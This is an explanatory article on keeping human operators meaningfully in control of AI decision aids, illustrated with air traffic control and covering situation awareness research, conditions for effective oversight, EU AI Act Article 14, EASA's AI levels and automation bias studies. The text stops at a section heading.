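# Keeping a human in the loop at every step of an AI decision aid: shared situation awareness between operator and machine

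## What do "in the loop" and "shared situation awareness" mean?

A decision aid is a computer system that gathers information, analyses it or recommends a choice for a person who is responsible for the decision. Air traffic controllers, pilots, ships' officers, emergency physicians and military commanders all use these aids, some of which now rely on machine learning. The operator is the person who uses the aid. Makers and regulators often promise that the operator will stay "in the loop", which can mean as little as clicking an accept button at the end. In a more ambitious design, the operator takes part in every step, from the first sensor reading to the final action, and keeps an understanding of the situation that is as current as the machine's data. Researchers call that common understanding shared situation awareness. Much of what they know about it comes from human factors, the study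 of how people work with equipment, and especially from research in cockpits and radar rooms.

For example, an air traffic controller might be responsible for a sector of airspace in which two airliners are flying at the same altitude on converging paths. A decision aid detects the convergence and proposes a new heading for one airliner. The controller can accept, change or ignore the proposal, and is responsible for the outcome in every case. Whether the controller is in the loop depends partly on which steps require the controller's input and partly on what the controller understands when giving it.

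### Perception, comprehension and projection

Controllers have long called that understanding "the picture". The formal term is situation awareness. Its most widely used definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1988 divided it into three levels, each building on the one before. Perception means noticing the relevant elements of a situation and their current state. Comprehension means understanding what those elements together mean for the person's goals. Projection means predicting what those elements will do in the near future.

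Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, worked out what the three levels contain for controllers who handle aircraft between airports. They interviewed eight experienced controllers, all instructors at the US Federal Aviation Administration's academy, for an hour and a half each, after replaying one or two real incidents to jog their memories. They started from the controller's goals, broke each goal into the decisions it requires, and identified what a person would need to know to make each decision.

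For the two airliners, the list is roughly as follows. The controller perceives each aircraft's position, heading, altitude and speed, and whether its pilot has correctly repeated the last instruction. The controller comprehends how far apart the two are now, how that distance compares with the prescribed minimum, and whether either has strayed from its assigned route. The controller projects how far apart they will be further along their routes. For any remedy, the controller also projects how large a turn one aircraft would need, whether the turn would create a new conflict with a third, how much extra fuel it would burn, and how much work it would make for the controller of the next sector. Endsley and Rodgers listed what controllers would ideally like to know, and they acknowledge that real controllers often have to manage with less.

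A person can have the lower levels of situation awareness without the higher ones. A novice may see everything on the screen that an expert sees and still not understand what it means. Endsley and Rodgers cite an earlier study of controllers' operational errors, by Rodgers and Nye, in which 14 percent of the errors involved misidentifying information on the radar display, a failure of perception. About 47 percent involved "inappropriate use of displayed data", which Endsley and Rodgers count as failures of comprehension or projection. (Some errors fell into both groups.) In the larger group, the controller had the information on the screen but did not draw the right conclusion from it, so displaying more information does not guarantee better situation awareness. The errors in that group tended to be less severe, except that those involving conflict alerts, the automatic warnings that two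 aircraft are getting too close, tended to be more severe.

Endsley and Rodgers also distinguish situation awareness from the decision that follows it. A veteran can follow procedure and still decide badly because their picture of the situation is wrong, and a beginner who understands the situation may not know what to do. Without this distinction, it is easy to blame an operator's error on lost awareness when the error is the only evidence of the loss. Awareness can explain errors only if it is measured separately from them. Such measures exist, and the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review focused mainly on military operations, cites a count by Endsley of 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the count doesn't show how often the prediction failed.

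### Team awareness and shared awareness

Few operators work alone, and Endsley's definition extends to groups in two ways that are easy to confuse. Team situation awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness their own task requires. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which two members have the same awareness of what they both need to know.

Endsley and Rodgers recount a near-collision between two wide-body jets, a DC-10 and an L-1011. A controller had noticed that the two might come into conflict, but then became absorbed in secondary tasks, stopped following them, and did not mention them to the colleague who took over the position. One of the pilots avoided the collision with a last-minute manoeuvre that injured twenty-four people. By Endsley's definition, the team's situation awareness fell short because the person who needed to know about the danger at the critical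 time did not, even though someone else on the team had known.

Shared awareness concerns only the information that both people need for their tasks. Suppose the controller with the two converging airliners turns one of them towards a neighbouring sector. Both controllers now need its new heading, and if one thinks it is flying north-east and the other thinks east, their shared awareness is poor. The second controller doesn't need to know about the first's other traffic, and a display that showed all the traffic to both would be cluttered. Shared awareness can be high even when team awareness is not. For example, the controllers may agree perfectly about the aircraft passing between them while one of them has missed a thunderstorm that matters only in his own sector. They can also agree on something false. If both rely on the same faulty altitude reading, they have the same awareness of the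 altitude, and neither has a reason to question it.

The National Academies committee applies both ideas to teams in which one member is a machine, and it expects the overlap to be hard to achieve. People and AI systems take in information through different sensors and sources, and they interpret it with different models. The controller hears hesitation in a pilot's voice, while the aid receives position reports from more aircraft than anyone could follow at once. Someone has to design the displays and procedures to make the two accounts agree.

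### Why a machine has a situation representation

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "situation representation" rather than "awareness" for the machine, to avoid personifying AI. The term covers the data a system collects about its surroundings, its own state and the user, and the processing that lets it extrapolate to the near future. Collection, processing and extrapolation closely match Endsley's three levels, so EASA can call the result the machine equivalent of situation awareness.

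The National Academies committee uses looser language. It writes of AI systems that develop their own situation awareness and even of "AI self-awareness", though it explains in a footnote that this means only a system's ability to track its own performance and capabilities, with no implication of consciousness. (Research on AI alignment uses "situational awareness" for a separate subject, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.) EASA also uses looser language a page after introducing its term, when it asks for systems that can modify their "individual situation awareness" at the user's request.

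The distinction is useful in practice because a decision aid can correctly compute and store a conflict between two airliners while no person is aware of it. If a designer then says that the system is aware of the conflict, it sounds as though somebody is dealing with it.

EASA wants situation awareness to be shared in both directions, so the aid should reinforce the user's awareness with information that fits the current phase of the work, and the user should be able to correct the aid's representation of the situation. If the controller has just agreed a descent with one of the two pilots by radio, and the aid's data still show that aircraft in level flight, the controller needs a way to enter the change. EASA reserves this kind of sharing for what it calls collaboration, in which person and machine work jointly and can redistribute tasks as they go. It does not expect a common view of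 the situation in cooperation, where the machine helps with the user's goal under a fixed division of labour.

### Four steps, from radar return to turn

The term "human in the loop" is vague unless it specifies which part of the work involves the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, sorted the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree, so a system may do almost all of the analysis while a human carries out every action.

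For the two airliners, the aid first gathers radar positions, reported altitudes, flight plans and winds, and merges them into one track for each aircraft. A controller in the loop would confirm these inputs before later steps use them, for instance by checking that the flight plan on file is the one the pilot is following. No one could approve every radar return separately, so the controller would have to approve something coarser, such as the whole set of tracks or only the entries where two sources disagree.

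Next the aid analyses the tracks by extending both paths forward and computing how close the aircraft will come. If the distance falls below the minimum, it marks the pair as a conflict. The computation typically assumes that both aircraft will hold their course or follow their filed plans. Being in the loop means judging whether the conflict is real, and confirming or dismissing it before the aid looks for a remedy. The controller who has just agreed a descent by radio might dismiss this one at once.

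If the conflict stands, the aid selects a remedy, in this case a new heading for one aircraft. The controller compares it with alternatives, including some the aid may not have listed, such as a change of altitude or a turn for the other aircraft, and considers the effect on nearby traffic. The controller then accepts, alters or rejects the heading. Most people probably have this step in mind when they speak of a human in the loop.

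Finally, the decision has to be carried out. The controller may speak the instruction over the radio, or the aid may transmit it as a data message once the controller releases it. The pilot reads the instruction back, the controller checks the readback, and the radar shows whether the aircraft turns. In Rodgers and Nye's study, 36 percent of operational errors involved communication, and 20 percent involved readback.

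The three levels of awareness (perception, comprehension and projection) all take place during the first two of the four steps, gathering and analysis. Selection and execution draw on the result. An aid that takes over gathering and analysis therefore does the work that would otherwise have given the controller a picture of the situation. A controller who enters only at the selection step sees a finished proposal and has to reconstruct the situation behind it to judge whether the heading is any good. This is the reason to involve the operator at every step, rather than only at the last one or two.

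### In, on and out of the loop

An operator is in the loop at a given step if the process cannot continue past that step until the operator acts or approves it. An operator is on the loop if the machine proceeds while the operator supervises and can stop or change what it does. An operator who is out of the loop neither approves the step nor supervises it. The quickest way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask what happens when the controller does nothing. If the controller is in the loop, no instruction goes out and the airliners keep converging. If the controller is on the loop, the aid sends the heading and one airliner turns. The same happens if the controller is out of the loop, but no one at the console could have prevented it. Requiring approval is not automatically the cautious choice, because in the air, not deciding also has consequences.

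One aid can combine these arrangements, with the controller on the loop while the aid gathers data and in the loop when it selects a heading. Regulators are also considering operations with nobody in either position. The proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper (EASA, 2026), put out for comment until 12 August 2026, covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent from the operation.

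Writers use "on the loop" for different degrees of human control. In *Humanwashing*, a critique of the whole vocabulary, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) write that it usually means a human who could intervene but does not have to. The National Academies committee uses it in a weaker sense, for AI operations that run too fast, or handle too much data, for people to manage by hand. In such cases the committee sees "no expectation that people will be able to monitor or intervene" before an error occurs, though people may still be able to switch the automation off or change its behaviour from an outer control loop. In this weaker sense, the controller might learn of a bad heading only after the airliner had turned, and could then disable the aid.

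Part of the confusion comes from the word "loop", which Wilson and colleagues trace to two sources. Engineers who worked on remotely operated machines drew a control loop, in which sensors send signals to a controller, the controller sends commands to motors, and the motors change what the sensors pick up next. A human joins that loop by issuing or approving commands. Everyday speech has an information loop. When a colleague promises to keep someone in the loop about a project, that person expects news but does not normally expect to act on it. When human-factors researchers write about operators who are "out of the loop", they often mean people outside the information loop, who have lost track of what the automation is doing.

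An operator can be in one loop but not the other. A trainee who follows every track from beside the controller has the information but no control. The opposite is true of a controller who accepts each proposed heading without looking at the traffic. A log of that session would still show human approval at every step.

Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the loop metaphor for decision systems. They argue that commands in a real control loop return to the place the signals came from, whereas a decision system draws on many scattered sources and its output does not normally go back to them. That seems right for software that scores loan applications. It fits air traffic control less well, because the aircraft turns to the heading it receives and the turn appears on the radar that feeds the aid. Their objection that the term is vague is harder to answer. They note that a typical definition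 requires only human input "at some level" of the process, which the inattentive controller provides.

Aviation procedures already try to connect the two loops. Under what EASA calls the "two man rule", a second person must cross-check certain decisions before anyone acts on them. The check catches errors and keeps the second person aware of what the first is doing. EASA wants AI systems to be able to request the same kind of check from their users, early enough and with enough information for the users to intervene meaningfully. The check keeps people aware only if they look before approving, and EASA concedes in a 2026 paper on its approach to AI that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

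## What must a person be able to do for oversight to be real?

A controller who clicks "accept" without looking is in the loop by any procedural definition, so an account of real oversight has to describe the person as well as the procedure. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this reliably, and so oversee effectively, only under four conditions. Some action available to the person must be able to avert the risk (causal power). The person must know that the risk exists and which action would avert it (epistemic access). They must be able to choose that action and carry it out (self-control), and they must want to (fitting intentions).

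### The four conditions at the radar screen

The controller with the two converging airliners can reject the aid's heading and give another by radio, but has causal power only if doing so can still change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. Even a working button can give the controller little power. Suppose the aid sends its heading to the cockpit unless the controller objects within two seconds. Hardly anyone could read the proposal, judge it and press the button in time. The controller's power also depends on how far apart the airliners are. If they are already very close when the aid first displays the conflict, the controller may have full authority over the aid but no instruction left that would keep the aircraft the prescribed distance apart.

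Epistemic access overlaps with situation awareness but is wider. Here, Endsley's three levels describe what the controller knows about the airliners. To oversee the aid, the controller must also know what it is doing, where it tends to go wrong, how to influence it and what an intervention would lead to. If the aid predicts conflicts from filed flight plans, for example, the controller must realise that its prediction leaves out the descent they agreed by radio a minute ago. The controller needs only enough knowledge for the task, so they can oversee the aid well while knowing far less than it stores, though researchers disagree about how much less.

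Self-control depends heavily on working conditions. Sterz and colleagues define it as the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through. Exhaustion or boredom can take it away. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. A controller who watches an aid handle light traffic at four in the morning is in much the same position. On their account, haste alone does not remove self-control. They count a worker who slams the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a factory robot injures someone, as having made a real decision, though they admit that others might call it a jolt rather than a decision.

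Controllers want to keep aircraft apart, but their jobs can also give them conflicting goals, which makes the condition of fitting intentions harder to meet. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both invite the best candidates to interview and check the hiring software for unfairness. A controller whose supervisors count delays faces a milder version of that conflict. Accountability can also weaken oversight, because people who have to file a report every time they override a system may let a doubtful output stand. A rule that makes controllers justify rejections but not acceptances therefore gives them a reason to accept.

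All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each a given job requires. They derived the conditions by analysing what risk reduction involves and did not test them on overseers at work. I expect such a list to be more useful for explaining why an arrangement failed than for predicting how often one will succeed.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) instead defines effective oversight by its results, namely how far it makes harm less likely and less severe. Markus Langer and Kevin Baum worked on both this definition and the four conditions, and the two approaches are compatible. An air traffic authority can check the four conditions before an aid goes into service, but it can count harms only afterwards.

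According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A controller who could not have known that a heading was dangerous is therefore not to blame for the turn, even if their approval was logged. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" in organisations that give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. Overseers may sense when they lack real control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

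None of the four conditions requires a person to check every item, and doing so can make oversight worse. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had twenty minutes to check an AI model's grades for 82 student answers, or less than fifteen seconds per answer. Participants often went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistake they expected from the model, or concentrating on borderline cases. They also liked checking answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but ease and enjoyment are a poor guide to where the errors are. The evidence is participants' own impressions, and exam grading is very different from air traffic control, but the same shortage of time arises in any job where items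 arrive faster than a person can judge them.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that covers many uses affecting health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The article's fourth paragraph lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

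The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor its operation, including for anomalies. For the controller, that means knowing that the aid's predictions get worse when pilots leave their filed routes to avoid a storm, and noticing if a track on the screen has frozen.

The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it. Sterz and colleagues find this requirement out of place, because the Act singles out one psychological effect when exhaustion, motivation and several other biases matter too. Being aware of a bias is also a weaker safeguard than being able to resist it.

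The person must also be able to interpret the output correctly. When the aid highlights two airliners, the controller needs to know whether it predicts they will come too close on their present headings or only on their filed routes.

The overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal has limits, because an air traffic controller can cancel a bad heading, but by then the airliner may have flown several miles in the wrong direction.

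Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". A factory robot has an obvious safe state, but an air traffic aid doesn't, because the airliners keep converging after it stops. Stopping the aid is safe only if the controller can take over at once, which depends on how well they followed the traffic while the aid was running.

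Sterz and colleagues match these abilities to their own conditions. Overriding and stopping need causal power and self-control, while understanding and interpreting amount to epistemic access. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The condition of fitting intentions has little direct equivalent in the Act, because the law deals more with what people do than with why they do it.

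So Article 14 does not generally require a person to take part in every step. A system that sent headings to cockpits by itself could comply if a controller understood it, watched it and could override or stop it. That controller would be on the loop. The article requires human approval only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Under its fifth paragraph, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

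Article 14 falls short of the more ambitious design in two other ways. It requires the provider to enable the person to notice a problem and intervene, but this does not guarantee that the person will do either. Sterz and colleagues also point out that its list of abilities omits the system's inputs, although understanding them can matter as much as understanding the output. Of the four steps from radar return to turn, the law therefore covers the first one least, and that is where an outdated flight plan would enter the calculation.

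These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in certain regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

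Neither date determines when the controller's aid must comply, because aviation has its own safety law. Articles 102 to 109 of the AI Act require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account in sectors of this kind (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 108 does this for aviation by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA (2026) says authorities must apply that regulation consistently with the AI Act. Article 14 will therefore apply to the control room through aviation rules, which EASA is drafting.

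### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority people hand over to them. Its March 2024 concept paper defines three levels, each with two parts, and a 2026 EASA paper adds a Level 0 for AI with no direct contact with the user. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the two airliners.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Air traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | The AI processes information in the background, with no link to a decision | Software sorts archived radar data |
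| 1A: augmentation | The user decides and acts | The aid highlights the converging pair |
| 1B: help with decisions | The user decides and acts, with help in choosing | The aid proposes a heading and the controller radios it to the pilot |
| 2A: cooperation | The AI can decide and act within a fixed division of tasks, and the user can override it | The aid sends headings for one predefined type of conflict |
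| 2B: collaboration | User and AI share a goal and redistribute tasks as they go | Controller and aid divide up the conflicts, and change the division when a storm closes a route |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | The AI decides and acts, and a person safeguards it remotely | The aid separates all traffic and a remote supervisor can step in |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | The AI decides and acts alone | Nobody supervises the aid |

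The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 depends on whether the controller or the aid carries out the decision. The aid belongs in Level 1B if the controller reads the proposed heading over the radio. If the aid transmits the heading itself once the controller approves it, the aid probably belongs in Level 2, even though the controller made the same choice.

EASA requires the capability to share situation awareness at Level 2B but not at Level 2A. At Level 1B, where the user makes every decision, EASA wants the system to be explainable but does not include shared awareness in the definition. So no level corresponds exactly to a design in which the operator approves each step and also shares situation awareness with the machine. A designer who wants both would have to combine the user's decision-making authority at Level 1B with the two-way communication of Level 2B.

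In EASA's example of collaboration, a pilot and an AI system descend an aircraft together. The system manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim and does not normally interfere with the throttles. Yet at Level 2 the user keeps full oversight, can override the system at any time and remains accountable for the operation. The pilot must therefore recognise when leaving the throttles alone would be a mistake. Shared situation awareness matters because the pilot cannot do this without a good knowledge of what the system is doing with the speed, and why.

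In addition to relying on human oversight, EASA will at first accept machine learning trained on labelled examples only outside the most safety-critical software categories. It will revisit this limit as experience accumulates. The limit reduces the harm a missed error can do, regardless of how good the operator is at catching errors.

### The proposed aviation rules

In November 2025 the agency began to turn this guidance into regulation with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14. The notice covers AI assistance and human-AI teaming (Levels 1 and 2), and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The specifications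 deal with human factors and ethics as well as the technical assurance of the AI. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that operators must understand a system's limitations and be able to intervene safely, and that the rules would bar safety-related systems from learning while in service. What an operator has learned about the aid's weaknesses would therefore still hold until someone installs an update.

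The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that humans "must remain the sole decision-making authority", and it cautioned against any framework that might seem to grant AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. Taken literally, this would rule out the parts of Level 2 in which the system selects an action itself. The rule would keep a person in the loop at the selection step, but it would not by itself ensure that the person understood what they were selecting.

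The proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, extends the guidance to the remote and unattended operations of Level 3. A blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises two forms of oversight in the draft. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring a human would otherwise do. According to the post, EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14.

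In remote oversight, the supervisor relies on alerts to know when to look. If the system misjudges a situation and raises no alarm, they have no reason to check, and if it does raise one, they start with little or no picture of the traffic. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with the AI Act, which requires that natural persons be able to oversee a high-risk system. People arguably still oversee it indirectly, by designing the monitoring software and reviewing its records. Gaube and colleagues count such work as oversight. In their framework, developers who track a system's behaviour over weeks provide a "systemic" layer alongside the people who watch it in real time. But developers who find a pattern of bad headings a month later are too late to stop those turns and can only prevent future ones.

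### Two American tests

A 2016 US law exempts some medical decision software from regulation as a device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, keeps software for time-critical decisions outside the exemption, because a clinician who must act at once has no time for that review. A program that raises an alarm for sepsis, for example, remains a device, and its maker has to meet the agency's device requirements. The FDA responds to the shortage of time by scrutinising the software rather than by demanding more approvals from the doctor.

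The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon. The directive also requires realistic testing and an interface that trained operators can understand, that shows the system's status and that includes clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These interface requirements resemble the conditions of epistemic access and causal power.

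The two policies treat time pressure in nearly opposite ways. The FDA treats too little time to review a recommendation as a reason to regulate the software. The Pentagon requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts certain supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vessels against time-critical attacks. The policies differ because a ship's crew that waits for a person to approve each interception may not survive, and because the targets are usually incoming missiles. Still, the exemption covers the cases in which the supervisor has the least time to catch a mistake, so preventing mistakes depends more on testing.

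### Green's objection, and what a rule could ask for

Ben Green doubts that oversight rules can work. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and argued, as Sterz and colleagues summarise it, that the policies assume without enough evidence that people can reliably supervise these systems. People sometimes accept wrong outputs and sometimes override correct ones. Training and displays of the system's confidence have helped only inconsistently. Critics add that organisations often buy an AI system because they expect it to outperform their staff, then appoint the same staff to catch its errors. If the overseers cannot catch them, the oversight rule does harm by making a flawed system look acceptable.

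The objection is strongest against rules that merely require a person to be present, and weaker as a claim about human ability in general. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did catch automated errors. They also describe a method that divides the work according to the machine's uncertainty. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system proceeds alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose freely. This works partly because the person's role is narrow. They skip the easy cases and cannot pick an answer outside the set, so they have less causal power than a controller who can reject every suggested heading.

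Green proposes requiring evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it. This is also the best reply to the objection, since a rule can require such proof. Article 14 leaves room for this. It requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and Sterz and colleagues expect courts to have to decide whether particular measures meet that standard. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants in early discussions whether "the expected human role" is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations", but this is not a binding test.

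For the air traffic aid, a simulator trial could provide the proof. The authority would plant errors in the aid's output, such as a false conflict, a missed real one, and a heading that sends an airliner towards a third aircraft. It would measure how many errors controllers caught, how quickly they caught them, and how many good proposals they rejected. The trial would need ordinary controllers on ordinary shifts, and errors rare enough that controllers weren't expecting them. Controllers would also have to get no more time than they do in real work, because someone who catches most planted errors with a minute to study each proposal may catch far fewer with ten seconds.

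## Why do operators lose track when a machine does part of the work?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the operators of industrial plants, described how engineers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. Those parts are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching a process in which little happens. Taking over is harder than ordinary operation because something has already gone wrong and the operator is out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated plants, where people hardly ever intervene, may need to spend the most on training operators. She called such results the ironies of automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these ironies now apply to AI software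 that carries out long tasks by itself.

Suppose the air traffic controller's aid has resolved every conflict correctly for months, then stops working on an afternoon of thunderstorms. The controller has to work out where every aircraft in the sector is going and separate them by hand, which they have hardly done since the aid arrived. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, a loss of awareness and skill that makes a person slow or unable to take over from automation. It has several causes, and a design that removes one can leave the others.

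### Watching instead of doing

*Over the Loop, Inside the Loop or Outside the Loop?* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024) describes how air traffic controllers go from using software as a tool to monitoring it as an assistant with its own delegated tasks. The screen may show the same tracks in both cases, but a controller who is monitoring doesn't have to work out where two airliners will be in five minutes, as they would when choosing a heading themselves.

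Endsley and Esin Kiris tested in 1995 whether this matters. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, at one of five levels of automation. At the first level, participants decided alone. At the second, the system made recommendations. At the third, it acted on its own choice if the participant agreed, and at the fourth, it acted unless the participant objected. At the fifth, it decided without them. The system then failed, and all participants had to continue without it.

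Participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. Full automation reduced situation awareness more than intermediate levels did. The loss was in comprehension. People who had worked with automation could still report the facts in front of them but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Their participants had no second task to distract them, which supports this conclusion.

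*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports that people responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Designers can also shift operators into passive monitoring by accident. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI decision aids often end up automating the analysis they were meant to support.

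### Missing feedback

An attentive operator can still lose track if the machine doesn't show what it is doing. A struggling colleague usually shows it, but an autopilot that is correcting harder and harder for a fault may hold the aircraft level until it disengages. Skraaning and Jamieson give two airline flights as examples in their classification of automation failures. On Aeroflot Nord flight 821, which crashed in 2008, the automation compensated for abnormal control conditions until it disengaged. On Air Transat flight 236, which ran out of fuel over the Atlantic in 2001, an automatic system masked the early signs of a leak.

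Operators can also lose track when nothing breaks. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, whose crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the autopilot flew the descent they had entered. Mumaw's *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) treats the display as the main problem in cases like this, because it leaves the crew with a wrong or incomplete idea of what the automation is doing.

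Operators get feedback as a by-product of doing a task by hand. An air traffic controller who reads a heading to a pilot hears at once if the pilot sounds unsure. If the aid sends the heading as a data message, the controller loses that cue unless the designer replaces it.

### Errors of omission and errors of commission

A good display helps only if the operator looks at it. Bainbridge cited laboratory work in which highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Automation also frees people to look elsewhere. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, drivers' situation awareness deteriorates under automation if they take up other tasks, but it can be better than in manual driving if experimenters ask them to watch the road. Automation's effect on awareness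 therefore depends partly on how people use the attention it frees.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two errors that result from automation bias. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not announce it. They make an error of commission when they follow the aid's advice without verifying it or despite contradictory information.

Skitka had 80 undergraduates each fly eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a button press. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

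The aid failed to announce six of the events. Participants who had the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while participants without one missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map. Participants followed this bad advice 3.92 times on average. Only one participant never followed it, and 23 percent followed it every time.

The participants probably relied on the aid's announcements to know when to look. Their own estimates do not suggest too much trust, because they thought the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when it was right 94 percent of the time. They knew it made mistakes and still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. They also do not seem to have been saving effort for the joystick, because they tracked the target no better than the other group and reported working just as hard.

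Participants with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. Every missed event counted the same in Skitka's simulation, but in a radar room one undetected conflict can matter more than a hundred that the aid finds, so an average improvement is much less reassuring there.

Drogoul and Palanque describe an image-recognition system for detecting debris on airport runways. It missed 215 of 1,781 objects, or about 12 percent. If runway inspectors come to look only where such a system detects debris, they will leave most of the missed objects on the runway.

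### What people check before they follow bad advice

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault. To verify the diagnosis, students had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds. The experimenters could therefore see which readings each student checked or ignored.

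In earlier studies of this kind, between 21 and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked every reading needed to verify it. The tendency was stronger in people who had never seen the aid fail, for instance during training. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did.

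Skipped checks explained only some of the errors. Some people saw the contradictory reading and discounted it. Others opened the right reading but did not take it in, which the researchers compare to "looking-but-not-seeing". This is a problem for anyone who audits human oversight from computer logs, because an operator who looked without seeing leaves the same log as one who checked properly.

### Lost skill

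An operator who has lost track of the situation can often catch up by studying the display, but one who has lost the skill needs practice. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose both manual control skills and the knowledge needed to diagnose faults, since people retain such knowledge by using it. She pointed out that former manual operators were running the automated plants of her time, with skills from the old job that their successors would have no chance to acquire.

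Mitchell and colleagues extend the concern to AI. People who learn a task with an AI system may never develop the expertise needed to check its work. Experts can also rely on it too heavily when they work slightly outside their specialty, as when an experienced programmer uses an AI system to write code in an unfamiliar language.

Laboratory experiments on automation bias cannot show how much skill people lose. They last only hours or days, and a student who struggles when the aid fails had little skill to begin with. On skill loss from AI, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on early studies and users' reports that their own skills have declined. They also cite brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this evidence measures how well an air traffic controller separates aircraft after five years of using an aid.

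### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

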